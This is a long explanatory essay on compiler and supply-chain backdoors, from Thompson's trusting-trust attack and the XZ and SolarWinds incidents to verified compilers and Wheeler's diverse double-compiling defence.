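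Researchers at the time estimated that about 4,000 apps contained the malicious code. Vice's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack* reports that Apple's internal emails, made public during its court case against Epic Games, mention more than 2,500 apps and 128 million users. In a statement quoted in *Apple App Store suffers its first large-scale attack* (Paganini, 2015), Apple said that it had removed the apps it knew of and was working with developers to rebuild them with the proper version of Xcode. A clean copy of Xcode was enough to fix the problem because an infected app could not corrupt anyone else's copy.

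In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, attackers installed a program called SUNSPOT on the company's build system. When the compiler started, SUNSPOT rewrote a source file, so the program that SolarWinds shipped contained a backdoor that wasn't in its source repository. SUNSPOT didn't reproduce itself through rebuilding. Anyone who built the same repository on a clean machine would have got a clean program, and Wheeler recommends comparing independent builds to catch this kind of attack.

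XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux distributions include. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years trying to gain control of the project, became a maintainer, and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor. The attacker hid the payload in compressed files in the public repository, where it did nothing by itself. A modified build script extracted it and put it into the compression library during the build. That script appeared only in the release archives, so people reading the repository wouldn't have seen it. On many systems, the library then changed the program that handles remote logins so that anyone with the right secret key could run commands on the computer.

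This backdoor reappeared in each build of the affected releases only because the malicious files were part of the release. It didn't copy itself into the build tools, and distributions removed it by returning to an older version. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, still rebuilt every binary package for its forthcoming release because it couldn't rule out that the backdoor had altered other packages while they were being compiled.

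There is one story of a fully self-reproducing attack outside a research laboratory. On his website, Wheeler relays Mike Stute's recollection of spending 15 days trying to fix a program before he realised that the compiler was putting unwanted code into it. Stute and his colleagues rebuilt the compiler from source, but the problem came back. A former graduate student had apparently altered the compiler to corrupt any new version of itself that it compiled and to add a backdoor to `login`. Stute told this story in answer to an online question about programmers' worst nightmares, and Wheeler mentions no independent confirmation.

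### Are there easier ways in?

XcodeGhost, SUNSPOT and the XZ backdoor worked without reproducing themselves, which supports Cox's view that attackers have easier options. Wheeler accepts this in his dissertation and lists some of those options. An attacker can exploit an accidental flaw in existing software, or replace a finished binary before its supplier releases it, perhaps by bribing an employee. An attacker can also hide malicious lines in the source code and hope that nobody reads them carefully, or even write a useful program, wait until people rely on it, and then add a backdoor.

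Wheeler replies that defenders already know how to detect all of these. Analysis tools find many accidental flaws, because programmers tend to make the same mistakes. Recompiling the source code can expose a swapped binary, and even if nobody checks, building the next version will often remove the malicious code. Careful readers can find malicious lines in source code. The trusting-trust attack survives all of these precautions, and Wheeler thought an organisation with enough money and patience, such as a government, might find it worth paying for.

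There is some evidence that government researchers have considered attacking build tools. Unit 42's *More Details on the XcodeGhost Malware and Affected iOS Apps* cites a 2012 presentation, leaked by Edward Snowden, in which researchers from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States proposed infecting apps through Xcode. But this was the simpler kind of attack, which a clean copy of Xcode would fix.

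Wheeler is right about what defenders can do, but they often don't do it, so an attacker may not have to defeat the available checks. Anyone could have found the extra build script in the XZ release archives by comparing them with the public repository, but Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor because remote logins on his system were using too much processor time. Developers who used infected copies of Xcode could have downloaded it from Apple. The InterBase password remained in released software for about seven years.

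A self-reproducing attack is therefore most worth the extra effort against careful targets. An organisation that reads its source code and rebuilds everything from it, on machines it controls, has a good chance of keeping out a counterfeit Xcode or malware like SUNSPOT. But if its copy of `strip` came from a corrupted seed, the same precautions would produce a new system full of backdoors.

Self-reproduction would also make the damage harder to repair. After the XZ backdoor, distributions could go back to older source code. A corrupted `strip` would corrupt new copies of itself even when they were built from clean source, so going back to an older version would not help. The maintainers would have to find a clean copy of the tool elsewhere or rebuild from a different seed, which is one reason some developers are trying to make the seed as small as possible.

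The small number of confirmed cases doesn't show how often people attempt the attack, because an attack designed to leave few traces is less likely to be noticed. But a backdoor that has to survive years of rebuilding also has more chances to fail. Thompson's did not last at PWB, where a bug in his code made the compiler grow and the group's experiments then broke the self-copying part.

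## What evaluations and proofs of source code leave unchecked

From the 1980s the US Defense Department rated computer systems against written criteria, and the top rating required mathematical proofs about the design. Researchers have since proved theorems about the source code of entire compilers and operating system kernels. Both methods go much further than reading source code, but Thompson's attack could get past them because the binary can differ from the approved design and the proved source.

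### The top class of the Orange Book

The criteria came from the Orange Book, which the Department of Defense (1985) issued as a revision of a 1983 edition. They sort systems into four divisions, from D (minimal protection) to A (verified protection). The top class, A1, has the same security features as B3, the class below it, but requires stronger evidence that they work.

The strategy was to keep the trusted computing base small. In the Orange Book, this term covers the security-relevant parts of the running system, and from B3 upwards developers had to keep everything else out of it. If the base enforces the rules properly, most other components "can be completely untrusted". For example, such a base will stop a malicious text editor from copying secret text into an unclassified file. By this definition, the compiler that built the base isn't part of it.

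To get an A1 rating, developers had to do the following, among other things:

- write a mathematical model of the security policy and prove that it was consistent with its axioms
- write a formal specification of the design and show that it agreed with the model, by formal proof where the tools for that existed
- show informally that the hardware and software matched the specification, partly by mapping it onto the source code by hand
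- control all changes to the specifications, the source code and the binaries (configuration management)
- make sure that customers received exactly what was in the master copy (trusted distribution)

The criteria required formal proofs about the design but not about the source code. The testing team had to analyse both the source code and the machine code, which might have exposed a backdoor in a small kernel. But the criteria didn't explain how the team should establish that the two matched.

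The configuration management requirements came closest to covering the compiler. B3 already required tools for building a new version from source code and for comparing it with the previous version to confirm that only the intended changes had been made. A1 also required that the comparison tools be "maintained under strict configuration control" and that safeguards protect the master copies of all material used to generate the trusted computing base. That material presumably includes the compiler, though the A1 requirements never mention one.

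These rules protect a clean compiler against later tampering, but they do little about one that was already compromised when it arrived. Suppose a developer builds version 7 of a kernel with a backdoored compiler, and later builds version 8 with the same compiler. Both kernels contain the backdoor, so comparing them shows only the changes the programmers made to the source code. The comparison would expose the attack only if the backdoor got into the compiler between the two builds.

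Trusted distribution has a similar limit, because even a perfect delivery system would deliver a backdoor inserted before shipment. In their 2002 retrospective, Karger and Schell recall adding a second backdoor to Multics, in a routine called `hcs_$set_ring_brackets_` on the development machine at MIT. Honeywell, the manufacturer, then shipped it to the Pentagon's installation. The backdoor was harmless unless one instruction was changed. It went unnoticed until about a year after their report was published, when it caused an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. Configuration management might have caught the backdoor at MIT.

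The Orange Book mentions compilers in its section on systems beyond class A1. The Department of Defense expected future developers to verify the source code too, and future evaluations to consider the correctness of compilers, assemblers and loaders. It thought most of these improvements were beyond the technology of the time.

Karger and Schell remember A1 as stricter. They write that their 1974 warning about compilers was the basis for an A1 requirement to generate new versions with "a compiler maintained under strict configuration control". In the published Orange Book, the words about strict control apply to the comparison tools. Their recollection is still good evidence of what the drafters intended, because the book's acknowledgements list Schell among its original architects. But a manufacturer who followed only the text could have earned the rating without asking where its compiler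 came from. Even on Karger and Schell's reading, the control begins with whatever compiler binary the manufacturer already had.

They are harsher about testing, and in 2002 they called quality assurance and authorised hacking "utterly useless" for finding malicious code that responds only to a secret key. They were also dismayed by a proposal to have student hackers test voting machines. They accept that such tests find some kinds of flaw, but a team's failure to find any does not show that there are none.

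They recommend a small, verifiable security kernel of the kind A1 was meant for, which they consider an effective answer to malicious software. This is convincing for malicious programs that run on top of the kernel, but much less so for a compiler that corrupts the kernel while building it. They mention only configuration control as a defense against such a compiler.

### Everything that could have altered the base

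If the term "trusted computing base" is used in its wider sense, which covers more than the running system, the attack makes it a long list. The list includes the programs that enforce security in the running system, every tool that could have altered their binaries, such as the compiler, assembler, linker and `strip`, every tool that could have altered those tools, and so on. For most systems, the list of software ends at the bootstrap seed or at whatever was used to build the seed, which may no longer be known.

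Some of these tools may no longer exist. If version 7 of a compiler built version 8 and was later deleted, version 7 still belongs on the list, because a backdoor it inserted could remain in version 8.

Recompiling from source doesn't much shorten the list of what is left unchecked. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to hand over the Multics source code so that the Air Force could recompile the system itself, but the Air Force would still have relied on the PL/I compiler.

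A smaller kernel doesn't reduce the set of tools that must be trusted to build it. Karger and Schell complained that one Linux security module, with its example policy, took up 1,767 kilobytes, compared with about 628 for the whole Multics kernel of 1973. Such figures are a reasonable measure of how much there is to review in the running system, but they leave out tools such as GCC, which a developer relies on just as much to build a tiny kernel as a huge one.

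A claim about the finished system therefore needs either evidence about each of these tools or evidence about the finished binary that is valid regardless of what the tools did. People who prove programs correct have tried both approaches.

### A malicious binary from proved source code

A test covers only the inputs that somebody tries, while a proof can cover all of them. Researchers state the property they want in a formal logic, and a program called a theorem prover checks every step of the argument. Around 2000 Wolfgang Goerigk, a computer scientist at the University of Kiel, showed that even a proof that a compiler's source code is correct doesn't rule out Thompson's attack.

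His slides, Goerigk (2000), *Proving Preservation of Partial Correctness with ACL2*, divide the construction of a correct compiler into three steps:

1. Define which machine code counts as a translation of each program, and prove that such translations are correct.
2. Write a compiler in a high-level language and prove that it follows the definition.
3. Turn the compiler's source code into a binary and prove that the binary is correct too.

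Researchers had worked on the first two steps for decades, but on the third he found "virtually nothing, only demands". In practice, people used a bootstrap test like GCC's comparison of stages 2 and 3, in which a compiler has to reproduce itself exactly from its own source code.

Goerigk's counterexample uses a small language resembling Lisp and a simulated machine with six kinds of instruction. He worked in ACL2, a theorem prover in which people write programs and theorems in the same dialect of Lisp. A bachelor's thesis by Würthinger (2006), *Formal Compiler Verification with ACL2*, goes through the example with the code. The main theorem is that if the compiled version of any well-formed source program gives a result, it is the result an interpreter would get by running the source code. The compiled program may still run out of memory and stop without giving a result. Proving the theorem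 takes more than 100 smaller theorems, and the proof is more complicated than the compiler.

Let *s* be the compiler's proved source code, and write *m*(*p*) for the binary that a compiler *m* produces from a program *p*. The attacker makes a malicious compiler binary *b* that behaves as follows:

- *b*(*s*) = *b*, so from the proved source code it produces a copy of itself.
- *b*(`login`) is a version of `login` with a backdoor.
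- For every other program *p*, *b*(*p*) is a correct translation.

Würthinger does this by adding two `if` tests to the correct compiler, plus a self-reproducing function that works much like the quine in Thompson's lecture. Now somebody who has only *b* builds the proved compiler and runs the bootstrap test:

1. *b* compiles *s*. The result is *m*<sub>1</sub> = *b*(*s*) = *b*.
2. *m*<sub>1</sub> compiles *s*. Since *m*<sub>1</sub> is *b*, the result *m*<sub>2</sub> is *b* again.
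3. *m*<sub>2</sub> compiles *s*, and *m*<sub>3</sub> is also *b*.

The test passes because *m*<sub>2</sub> and *m*<sub>3</sub> are identical. The compiler has reproduced itself from source code that was proved correct, but it still puts a backdoor into `login`.

The theorem about *s* remains true because nobody has changed *s*. But it describes how *s* behaves under the rules of the source language, and the computer runs the binary *b*. Applying the theorem to *b* also requires assuming that the compiler that translated *s* was correct, and here it wasn't. Proving that assumption from the compiler's own source code would require that it had been built by a correct compiler, and the same requirement applies to each earlier compiler.

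The bootstrap test still has value. Goerigk and Langmaack (2001), in *Will Informatics be able to Justify the Construction of Large Computer Based*, point out that a malicious compiler can pass it only by mistranslating its own source code. Suppose that *m*(*s*) = *m* and that this translation is correct. Then *m* does what *s* specifies, and since *s* is proved correct, *m* translates every program correctly. Testers who try other programs have to find the attacker's target among billions of candidates, but establishing that the single translation from *s* to *m* is correct rules out the attack completely.

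*Compiler Verification Revisited* (Goerigk, 2000) calls such a malicious program "surprisingly easy" to construct. It would be a poor weapon in practice. In Würthinger's version, the program copies itself only if the input matches the compiler's entire set of function definitions, so renaming one variable in them would stop the copying. The logical result still holds, because it needs only one counterexample. Thompson had already shown that reading source code isn't enough, and Goerigk's example shows that a proof about the source code isn't enough either.

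### Checking one translation by hand

Goerigk and Langmaack's answer was to let an untrusted compiler do the translation and then check the result. They compare this to checking a division by multiplying. People comparing the source code directly with the machine code would soon get lost, so the compiler goes through three intermediate languages, and the checkers compare each version with the next. This table traces the variable x in a function that computes x × y + 3, down to machine code for the Transputer processor.

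| Version | What stands for x |
|---|---|
| Lisp source code | `x` |
| Stack language | copy position 0 to position 2 |
| C-like language | copy word 0 to word 4 and word 1 to word 5 |
| Assembly code | `LDL 3 LDNL 0 LDL 3 STNL 4` and `LDL 3 LDNL 1 LDL 3 STNL 5` |
| Machine code | `73 30 73 e4` and `73 31 73 e5` |

The position numbers double in the third row because each value takes two words, one for its type and one for the value. In the last row, 7 stands for `LDL`, 3 for `LDNL` and e for `STNL`. The checkers only have to apply rules like these, which somebody has already proved correct. They don't need to understand the program. The whole function is 74 bytes. To keep the comparison manageable, the compiler doesn't optimise the code or rearrange its pieces.

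People check the compiled bytes by hand because a checking program would itself need a trustworthy compiler. This removes the need to trust the old compiler, but the work is very tedious and nobody may skip a line. The checkers must also trust the program that displays the bytes, since a corrupted one could show clean bytes in place of the real ones.

Goerigk and Langmaack also assume that the hardware works, because they consider processors far more reliable than software and say that processor makers take failures very seriously. This is a good reason to expect few accidental faults, but a much weaker reason to rule out sabotage, such as the altered processor A2. They make the same distinction for software, saying that mistakes follow statistical patterns while attackers act on purpose.

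### CompCert, CakeML and seL4

Later projects have applied proof to software that people can use. *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes CompCert, a compiler for C. CompCert covers Goerigk's first two steps. Leroy and his colleagues wrote most of it in the language of the theorem prover Coq and proved that the assembly code it generates behaves as the C program does. The guarantee does not hold if the C program does something the language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array.

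Coq then exports CompCert as OCaml source code, which an ordinary OCaml compiler turns into a binary. An attacker who corrupted the OCaml compiler could therefore produce a backdoored CompCert from proved source code, as in Goerigk's example. CompCert also relies on an ordinary preprocessor, assembler and linker, and some of the code that reads in the C text has not been proved correct.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues provide evidence that CompCert's proof is worth having anyway. They fed randomly generated programs to many compilers and found wrong translations in all of them. CompCert's wrong translations came from its unproved front end. The researchers also found an error in the formal description of the processor's assembly language, which set no limit on the size of a certain number. They found no bugs in CompCert's proved middle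 part, where other compilers had many. Random programs can reveal accidental bugs, but they would almost certainly miss a backdoor with a narrow trigger.

CakeML, a compiler for a language of the same name, also completes the third step. Its developers wrote it in the language it compiles and proved the source code correct in the HOL4 theorem prover. They then ran the compiler on its own source code inside the prover, as Kumar, Myreen and colleagues (2014) explain in *CakeML*. Each step of that calculation is a logical inference, so the result is a theorem that particular bytes of machine code correctly implement the compiler. No older compiler translates the source code, which removes the route Thompson used.

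The theorem applies only to those bytes, which still have to reach the user unchanged. An ordinary toolchain links them with a small amount of C code for reading and writing files. If somebody then ran a corrupted `strip`, like the one in the NixOS experiment, on the finished program, the theorem would still be true, but the user would be running a different program.

seL4 is a small operating system kernel written in C. The proof that its source code meets its specification originally assumed a correct compiler. Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013) removed most of that assumption in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*. They compiled the kernel, about 9,500 lines of C, with an unmodified copy of GCC. Next they used a formal model of the ARM processor to turn the resulting binary back into a logical description of what it does. Automatic solvers then showed, function by function,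 that this description agreed with the C code.

This is the same idea as Goerigk and Langmaack's hand check, except that software does the checking and can follow moderate optimisation. If GCC had added a backdoor to one of the checked functions, the comparison should have failed. Because the check starts from the linked binary, it also removes the need to trust the assembler and linker for those functions. The check doesn't cover the kernel's hand-written assembly routines or the instructions that control devices directly. Each new binary also needs a new check, whereas a proved compiler can be reused.

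| Method | What it establishes | Which tools people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hand check (Goerigk and Langmaack) | The compiler's binary is a correct translation of its proved source code | The program that displays the code, and the people checking it |
| CompCert | The generated assembly code behaves as the C program does | The OCaml compiler, the export from Coq, the preprocessor, parts of the front end, the assembler and the linker |
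| CakeML | Certain bytes correctly implement the compiler | The tools that join those bytes to the C code and install the result |
| seL4 binary check | Most of the kernel's binary matches its C source code | The checking tools and solvers, and anything that alters the binary afterwards |

All of them also depend on a theorem prover, on the definitions in the theorems and on the hardware.

### Definitions, provers and processors

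A proof that a compiler is correct establishes only what its definition of "correct" covers. Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* gives the usual definition, which is that the compiled program should have the same observable behaviour as the source program, such as the same sequence of calls to the operating system. What happens internally may differ. Under such a definition, a compiler could be correct even if the programs it builds take slightly longer when a digit of a secret key is 1, which may be enough for an attacker to work out the key.

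The proofs of seL4 and CompCert use different formal definitions of C, so someone who compiled seL4 with CompCert couldn't simply combine the two theorems.

Readers also have to check that the program they have is the one the proof covers. The compiler printed in Würthinger's thesis translates the first branch of every `if` twice and never translates the second. This is probably a mistake in the listing, since the thesis's example of compiled code contains both branches, but anyone who typed it in would get a broken compiler.

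Theorem provers are compiled programs too. The usual defence is to separate finding a proof from checking it, so that the part that searches can be large and unreliable as long as a small checker examines every step. But the checker still runs as a binary, and Goerigk and Langmaack warn that a corrupted compiler could have planted something in it. A prover's approval of itself doesn't show that it is correct. ezyang (2011), in *The new Reflections on Trusting Trust*, makes this point about type checkers powerful enough to prove their own correctness. A trivial checker that always reported itself as correct would pass, so someone first has to prove the checker correct in another language.

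An attack through the prover would be much harder than Thompson's. To slip a backdoor into CakeML this way, the attacker would have to make HOL4 accept a false theorem about particular bytes without disturbing the thousands of true theorems that people prove with it. Rechecking the proof with a separately written checker, built with other tools, would probably expose the attack. Diverse double-compiling applies similar reasoning to compilers. Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2022) used CakeML to build a theorem prover, described in *Candle*, and proved that its machine code accepts only valid proofs. They checked that proof in HOL4, so the result still depends on a prover, though an attacker would face more obstacles.

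The last assumption is that the processor behaves like its formal model. In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019) designed a simple processor and proved that it runs CakeML's output correctly. Their proof ends at a description of the circuit in a hardware design language. Unverified software then translated that description into a configuration for a programmable chip, much as a compiler translates source code.

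## Diverse double-compiling

A compiler with a self-copying backdoor can pass any test in which it rebuilds itself. Diverse double-compiling (DDC) therefore uses a second compiler with a different origin. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with this second compiler, compiles the same source code again with the resulting binary, and compares the final binary with the suspect one bit for bit. If the two match, and a few assumptions hold, the suspect binary corresponds to its source code.

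The programmer Henry Spencer described the idea in a few sentences he posted online in 1998. According to Wheeler, a 1970 exercise for finding compiler bugs had inspired Spencer, who never pursued the idea and eventually forgot it. Draper had come close in 1984 by suggesting that a backdoor could be removed by compiling the compiler with a "paraphrased" version of itself, or with a different compiler, and then compiling it again. Later writers proposed variations on this, but none pointed out that the final binary could be identical to the original.

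That observation makes the check practical, because comparing two files bit for bit is easy, whereas no program can decide in every case whether two different binaries behave the same way. If such a program existed, two other programs could each run it on the pair of them, then behave differently if it reported them equivalent and alike if it reported them different. Its result for that pair would be wrong either way. Exact comparison also lets outsiders check a compiler after its release, so users don't each have to rebuild it.

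For years nobody seems to have tried Spencer's idea. In 2004 a member of a GCC mailing list wrote that he knew of no such effort, and another answered, "I guess we all sorta hope someone else is doing it." Wheeler (2010) named the method, analysed it and demonstrated it on a small compiler in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a conference paper that first appeared in 2005. His 2009 dissertation added a formal proof and harder tests.

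### The procedure

Wheeler uses these names:

- `cA` is the suspect compiler binary, and `sA` is its supposed source code.
- `cP` is the parent, the compiler that supposedly built `cA`, and `sP` is the parent's source code.
- `cT` is the trusted compiler, a binary from another source.

He writes `c(s, x)` for the binary that compiler `x` produces from source code `s`. The check has two compilations:

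```
stage1 = c(sP, cT)
stage2 = c(sA, stage1)
```

The tester then compares `stage2` with `cA`. The parent is often an older version of the same compiler. If the compiler built itself, `sP` and `sA` are the same, and the tester compiles the same source twice. The 2005 paper covered only this case. The general version can also handle loops, such as a Java compiler written in C and a C compiler written in Java that build each other. The tester breaks the loop by using the trusted compiler in place of one of them.

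Wheeler recommends running a regeneration check before DDC, which repeats the original build to see whether `c(sA, cP)` equals `cA`. If it doesn't, the tester is probably missing something about how the supplier built the compiler, such as an option or a library version, and DDC would fail for the same reason. A corrupted compiler can also pass the check. Wheeler compares the check to the control in an experiment, and he found that many suppliers' compilers fail it because nobody recorded enough about the build.

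### An example with two ways to multiply

Compilers often have to multiply by ten, because programmers write numbers in decimal. To read 472, a compiler can start with 4, multiply by ten and add 7, then multiply by ten and add 2. So its own source code contains a multiplication by ten.

Imagine a compiler whose source code `sA` tells it to translate such a multiplication into the two `leaq` instructions from the `times10` example. The trusted compiler uses the processor's multiplication instruction instead:

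```
imulq $10, %rdi, %rax
```

This takes four bytes (`48 6b c7 0a`), and the two `leaq` instructions take eight. Both translations are correct. Assume that the suspect compiler built itself, so `sP` and `sA` are the same.

If `cA` is clean, the check goes as follows:

1. `cT` compiles `sA`. The result, `stage1`, multiplies with `imulq`, because `cT` translated it. But `stage1` is a working copy of the compiler that `sA` describes, so it translates other people's multiplications into `leaq`.
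2. `stage1` compiles `sA`. The result, `stage2`, therefore multiplies with `leaq`.
3. `cA` also multiplies with `leaq`, because a compiler with the same rules built it. The same reasoning applies to every other instruction, so the two files are identical.

Suppose `cA` contains a backdoor that it copies into every new version of itself. The trusted compiler doesn't insert this backdoor, so `stage1` and `stage2` are the same as before, and the comparison fails.

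| File | If `cA` is clean | If `cA` is corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| `cA` | `leaq` | `leaq` and the backdoor |
| Regeneration check, `c(sA, cA)` | `leaq` (matches `cA`) | `leaq` and the backdoor (matches `cA`) |
| `stage1` | `imulq` | `imulq` |
| `stage2` | `leaq` | `leaq` |
| Does `stage2` match `cA`? | Yes | No |

DDC does not need two different compilers to produce the same code. People often object that they never will, and Wheeler's website lists this objection among the misconceptions he finds hardest to dispel. In the example, `stage1` and `cA` differ even when both are clean. Two C compilers will almost certainly translate a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2 into different binaries, but both binaries will print 4. In DDC the program is itself a compiler, so its output is another binary.

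One sentence in the 2005 paper mistakenly requires `stage1` to match `cA` as well, which would make the clean compiler in the example fail. In Wheeler's later correction, the other file that should match is the result of the regeneration check.

### What Wheeler proved

The main theorem is that if `stage2` and `cA` are identical, then `cA` corresponds exactly to `sA`. It rests on three assumptions:

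- The trusted compiler translates `sP` correctly.
- `sP` specifies a compiler that translates `sA` correctly.
- `stage1`, `stage2` and the comparison are genuine, meaning that nothing interfered while the tester produced and compared the files.

Since `cT` translates `sP` correctly, `stage1` behaves as `sP` specifies and therefore translates `sA` correctly. So `stage2` corresponds to `sA`. If `cA` is byte-for-byte identical to `stage2`, it also corresponds to `sA`, even if an attacker built it.

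The trusted compiler can have bugs and even backdoors, as long as they don't affect this one compilation. In the dissertation, "trusted" means that the tester has justified confidence that they don't, which is close to what security engineers usually call "trustworthy".

The same condition applies to the environment, which includes the computer, its operating system and the program that compares the files. An attacker who controls the tester's machine could overwrite `stage2` with a copy of `cA` just before the comparison. The system that normally runs the suspect compiler could also supply a clean file whenever somebody copies the compiler but use a corrupted one whenever somebody runs it. To prevent this, Wheeler suggests shutting that system down and reading the file directly from its disk. He also recommends running DDC on a machine with no network connection.

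Wheeler also proved that an honestly built compiler will produce a match, but this proof needs more assumptions. The most demanding is determinism, which means that the parent compiler has to give the same output every time it compiles `sA`. Things like random numbers, the time of day, and parallel tasks that finish in a different order can change the output. Some Java compilers have ordered parts of their output by where data was stored in memory. The parent's source code also has to avoid operations whose results the programming language leaves open, since two correct compilers may treat them differently. `cT` doesn't have to be deterministic, because only the behaviour of `stage1` matters, not its exact bytes.

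If the parent compiler isn't deterministic, a clean compiler may fail the check, though a corrupted one still can't pass it. A mismatch shows only that at least one assumption is false. The suspect compiler may be malicious, the tester may have used the wrong version of a library, or someone may have added a few harmless unused bytes to the end of the file.

An automatic theorem prover found the proofs, and the one for the main theorem is only 19 lines long. A separate program checked every step. This leaves little doubt that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but testers still have to establish that the assumptions hold in a particular case.

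### Tests on real compilers

Wheeler began with Fabrice Bellard's Tiny C Compiler (tcc). He compiled an old version with GCC, then used each version to compile a newer one until he reached 0.9.22, which he treated as the suspect compiler. He also used GCC as the trusted compiler. This was enough to try out the procedure, but a backdoor in GCC aimed at tcc could have affected both sides of the comparison.

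The files didn't match at first, and it took Wheeler a lot of work to find the two causes. Instructions for x86 processors can store a small constant in one byte instead of four, and tcc's source code tests whether this is possible. But tcc compiled that test incorrectly, so a copy of tcc built by tcc sometimes chose the long form where a copy built by GCC chose the short one. The resulting programs behaved the same way but had different bytes. The other cause was that tcc set aside twelve bytes for certain numbers but filled only ten, leaving old memory contents in the last two. Wheeler changed the source code slightly to avoid both problems, and the files then matched.

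Wheeler next tested the two Lisp compilers from Goerigk's work, a correct one and one with a self-copying backdoor for `login`. He adapted them to Common Lisp so that he could use an existing compiler, GNU CLISP, as `cT`. Both suspects compiled an ordinary mathematical function correctly and passed the regeneration check, but `stage2` matched only the correct binary. The differences between `stage2` and the malicious binary showed that the malicious compiler contained extra code that looked for `login`. This was Wheeler's only test on a compiler that he knew to be malicious, and its backdoor wasn't designed to evade DDC.

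GCC was much harder to check because of its size. Wheeler's colleague Aaron Hatcher tried to check the copies that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution sponsored by Red Hat, but he could not rebuild them exactly, even with a Red Hat employee's help. So Wheeler built a fresh copy of GCC's C compiler and tested that instead, using Intel's commercial compiler, icc, as the trusted compiler. He used an old version of GCC, 3.0.4, because icc could not easily compile several newer ones.

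He then ran into three problems:

- GCC's build process writes the name of the working folder into the binary, so both builds had to use the same name.
- The build instructions used an outdated form of a standard command, and he had to switch the command back to its old behaviour.
- According to GCC's documentation, every stage of the build recompiles the whole compiler. In fact, the process copied a support library called libiberty from one stage to the next, and the finished binary was a mixture of code from two different compilers.

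The library problem took the longest to find. Once Wheeler changed the build process to recompile the library, the files matched bit for bit. The match shows that DDC can work on a compiler of GCC's size. It is not evidence about the copies of GCC that people were using, because Wheeler made the suspect binary himself. He also left the assembler, linker and operating system out of the check.

The developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler intended as a starting point for building whole systems, later applied DDC to their own binary. They compiled Mes on three distributions (Guix, Nix and Debian) with three major versions of GCC, and got identical results each time. They then repeated this with tcc, though Wheeler finds the details of that test sketchy. He thinks theirs is the first publicly acknowledged use of DDC on a binary apart from his own work. Malka and colleagues mention another project,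 Camlboot, which uses diverse compilation to check a compiler for OCaml.

Wheeler is pleased with the Mes result but says it increases confidence only to a limited extent. All three distributions used GCC and shared other important components, such as the C library and the Linux kernel, although in different versions. If the three copies of GCC had inherited a Mes-targeting backdoor from a common ancestor, they could have produced identical bad binaries.

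### Correspondence is not innocence

A match shows that the binary corresponds to its source code, but the source code may still be malicious. Wheeler says that DDC would not typically have caught the telemetry calls that Microsoft's compiler was adding to programs. A match makes source review worthwhile because the reviewer is reading an accurate description of the binary.

The reviewer has to read the parent's source code too, because of what Wheeler calls a "pop-up" attack. Suppose an attacker hides a self-copying backdoor in the source code of version 2 of a compiler and removes it from version 3, which the supplier builds with version 2. As in Thompson's attack, the new binary still contains the backdoor. A tester now applies DDC to version 3, with version 2 as the parent:

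1. The trusted compiler faithfully compiles the malicious source code of version 2, so `stage1` contains the backdoor.
2. `stage1` compiles the clean source code of version 3 and adds the backdoor to `stage2`.
3. `stage2` matches the suspect binary, because both contain the backdoor.

The theorem remains true, but one of its assumptions fails here because the source code of version 2 doesn't specify a compiler that translates version 3 correctly. Wheeler's safest remedy is to apply DDC to every release before anyone uses it to build the next one. Somebody also has to read what changed in each version, because the binary of version 2 corresponds to its malicious source code and DDC alone won't expose the attack.

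Reading the source code may not be enough either, because malicious code can be made to look innocent. Programmers have even held contests for writing such code in C. Wheeler points out that simple measures defeat many of the known tricks. For example, reformatting the source with a program can expose code disguised as comments.

A match also covers only the file tested, not other binaries said to come from the same source code. Few users will want to run DDC themselves, so Wheeler suggests that organisations they trust could do it and publish cryptographic hashes of the binaries and source code they have checked. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, which in practice identifies its exact contents.

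### How independent is the second compiler?

An attacker has to corrupt the trusted compiler as well as the suspect one to get past DDC. Wheeler argues that this is much harder, especially because the defender chooses the trusted compiler and can do so after the attack. The defender can also repeat the check with several compilers, and the attacker would then have to corrupt all of them.

How much a second compiler helps depends on whether the compilers were corrupted independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each compiler independently has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor that would affect the check. The probability that both contain one is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. With a third compiler, the probability that all three do is 1 in a million.

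Now add a 0.2% chance that a single cause has corrupted all of them. Perhaps the developers of each compiler used the same infected tool many years ago. This table shows the probability that all the compilers in the check are bad:

| Compilers in the check | Independent causes only | With a 0.2% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 0.20% |

The shared cause makes the probability for two compilers about 21 times as high, and adding a third compiler then hardly helps. Shared causes may matter even more than this, because a corrupted compiler passes only if `stage2` matches it bit for bit, which requires the trusted compiler to add exactly the same backdoor. Independent attackers are very unlikely to write identical code. Almost all the remaining risk therefore comes from shared causes, so a tester should put more effort into finding compilers with separate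 histories than into increasing the number of compilers.

Wheeler recommends a trusted compiler that shares no source code with the suspect and, ideally, was never compiled with any version of it, even when first built. An old compiler is a good choice if the tester can get an original copy, because its developers would have had to plan an attack on a compiler that did not exist yet. He also suggests using a different operating system and processor type, or rewriting the source code in an equivalent form before compiling it, so that a backdoor that looks for particular lines won't recognise them.

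By these standards, icc was a reasonable choice for the GCC test but not an ideal one. Wheeler considers it independent because Intel would have risked a lawsuit by copying GCC's source code into a commercial product, and because a separate organisation produced the binary. Neither reason rules out that somebody at Intel once compiled icc with GCC. He adds that this didn't matter because he was testing whether DDC works on a large compiler.

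A well-known experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson seems to count against relying on diversity. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system accepts the answer that most versions give. They tested such programs on a million inputs and found that when one version failed on an input, the others were more likely to fail on it too. One plausible reason is that different programmers find the same parts of a task difficult.

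Wheeler answers that the programs in the experiment had to agree on a huge range of inputs, while the compilers in DDC have to handle only one pair, `sP` and `sA`. Knight and Leveson were also studying unintentional mistakes. Two compilers might accidentally mistranslate the same line in the same way, and DDC would miss that error, but a self-copying backdoor has to be written deliberately.

This is a good answer for accidents. For deliberate corruption, Wheeler relies on defining a "trusted" compiler as one that the tester has good reason to think won't affect the result. The argument then depends on whether the tester's confidence is justified, and a shared history could make it unjustified.

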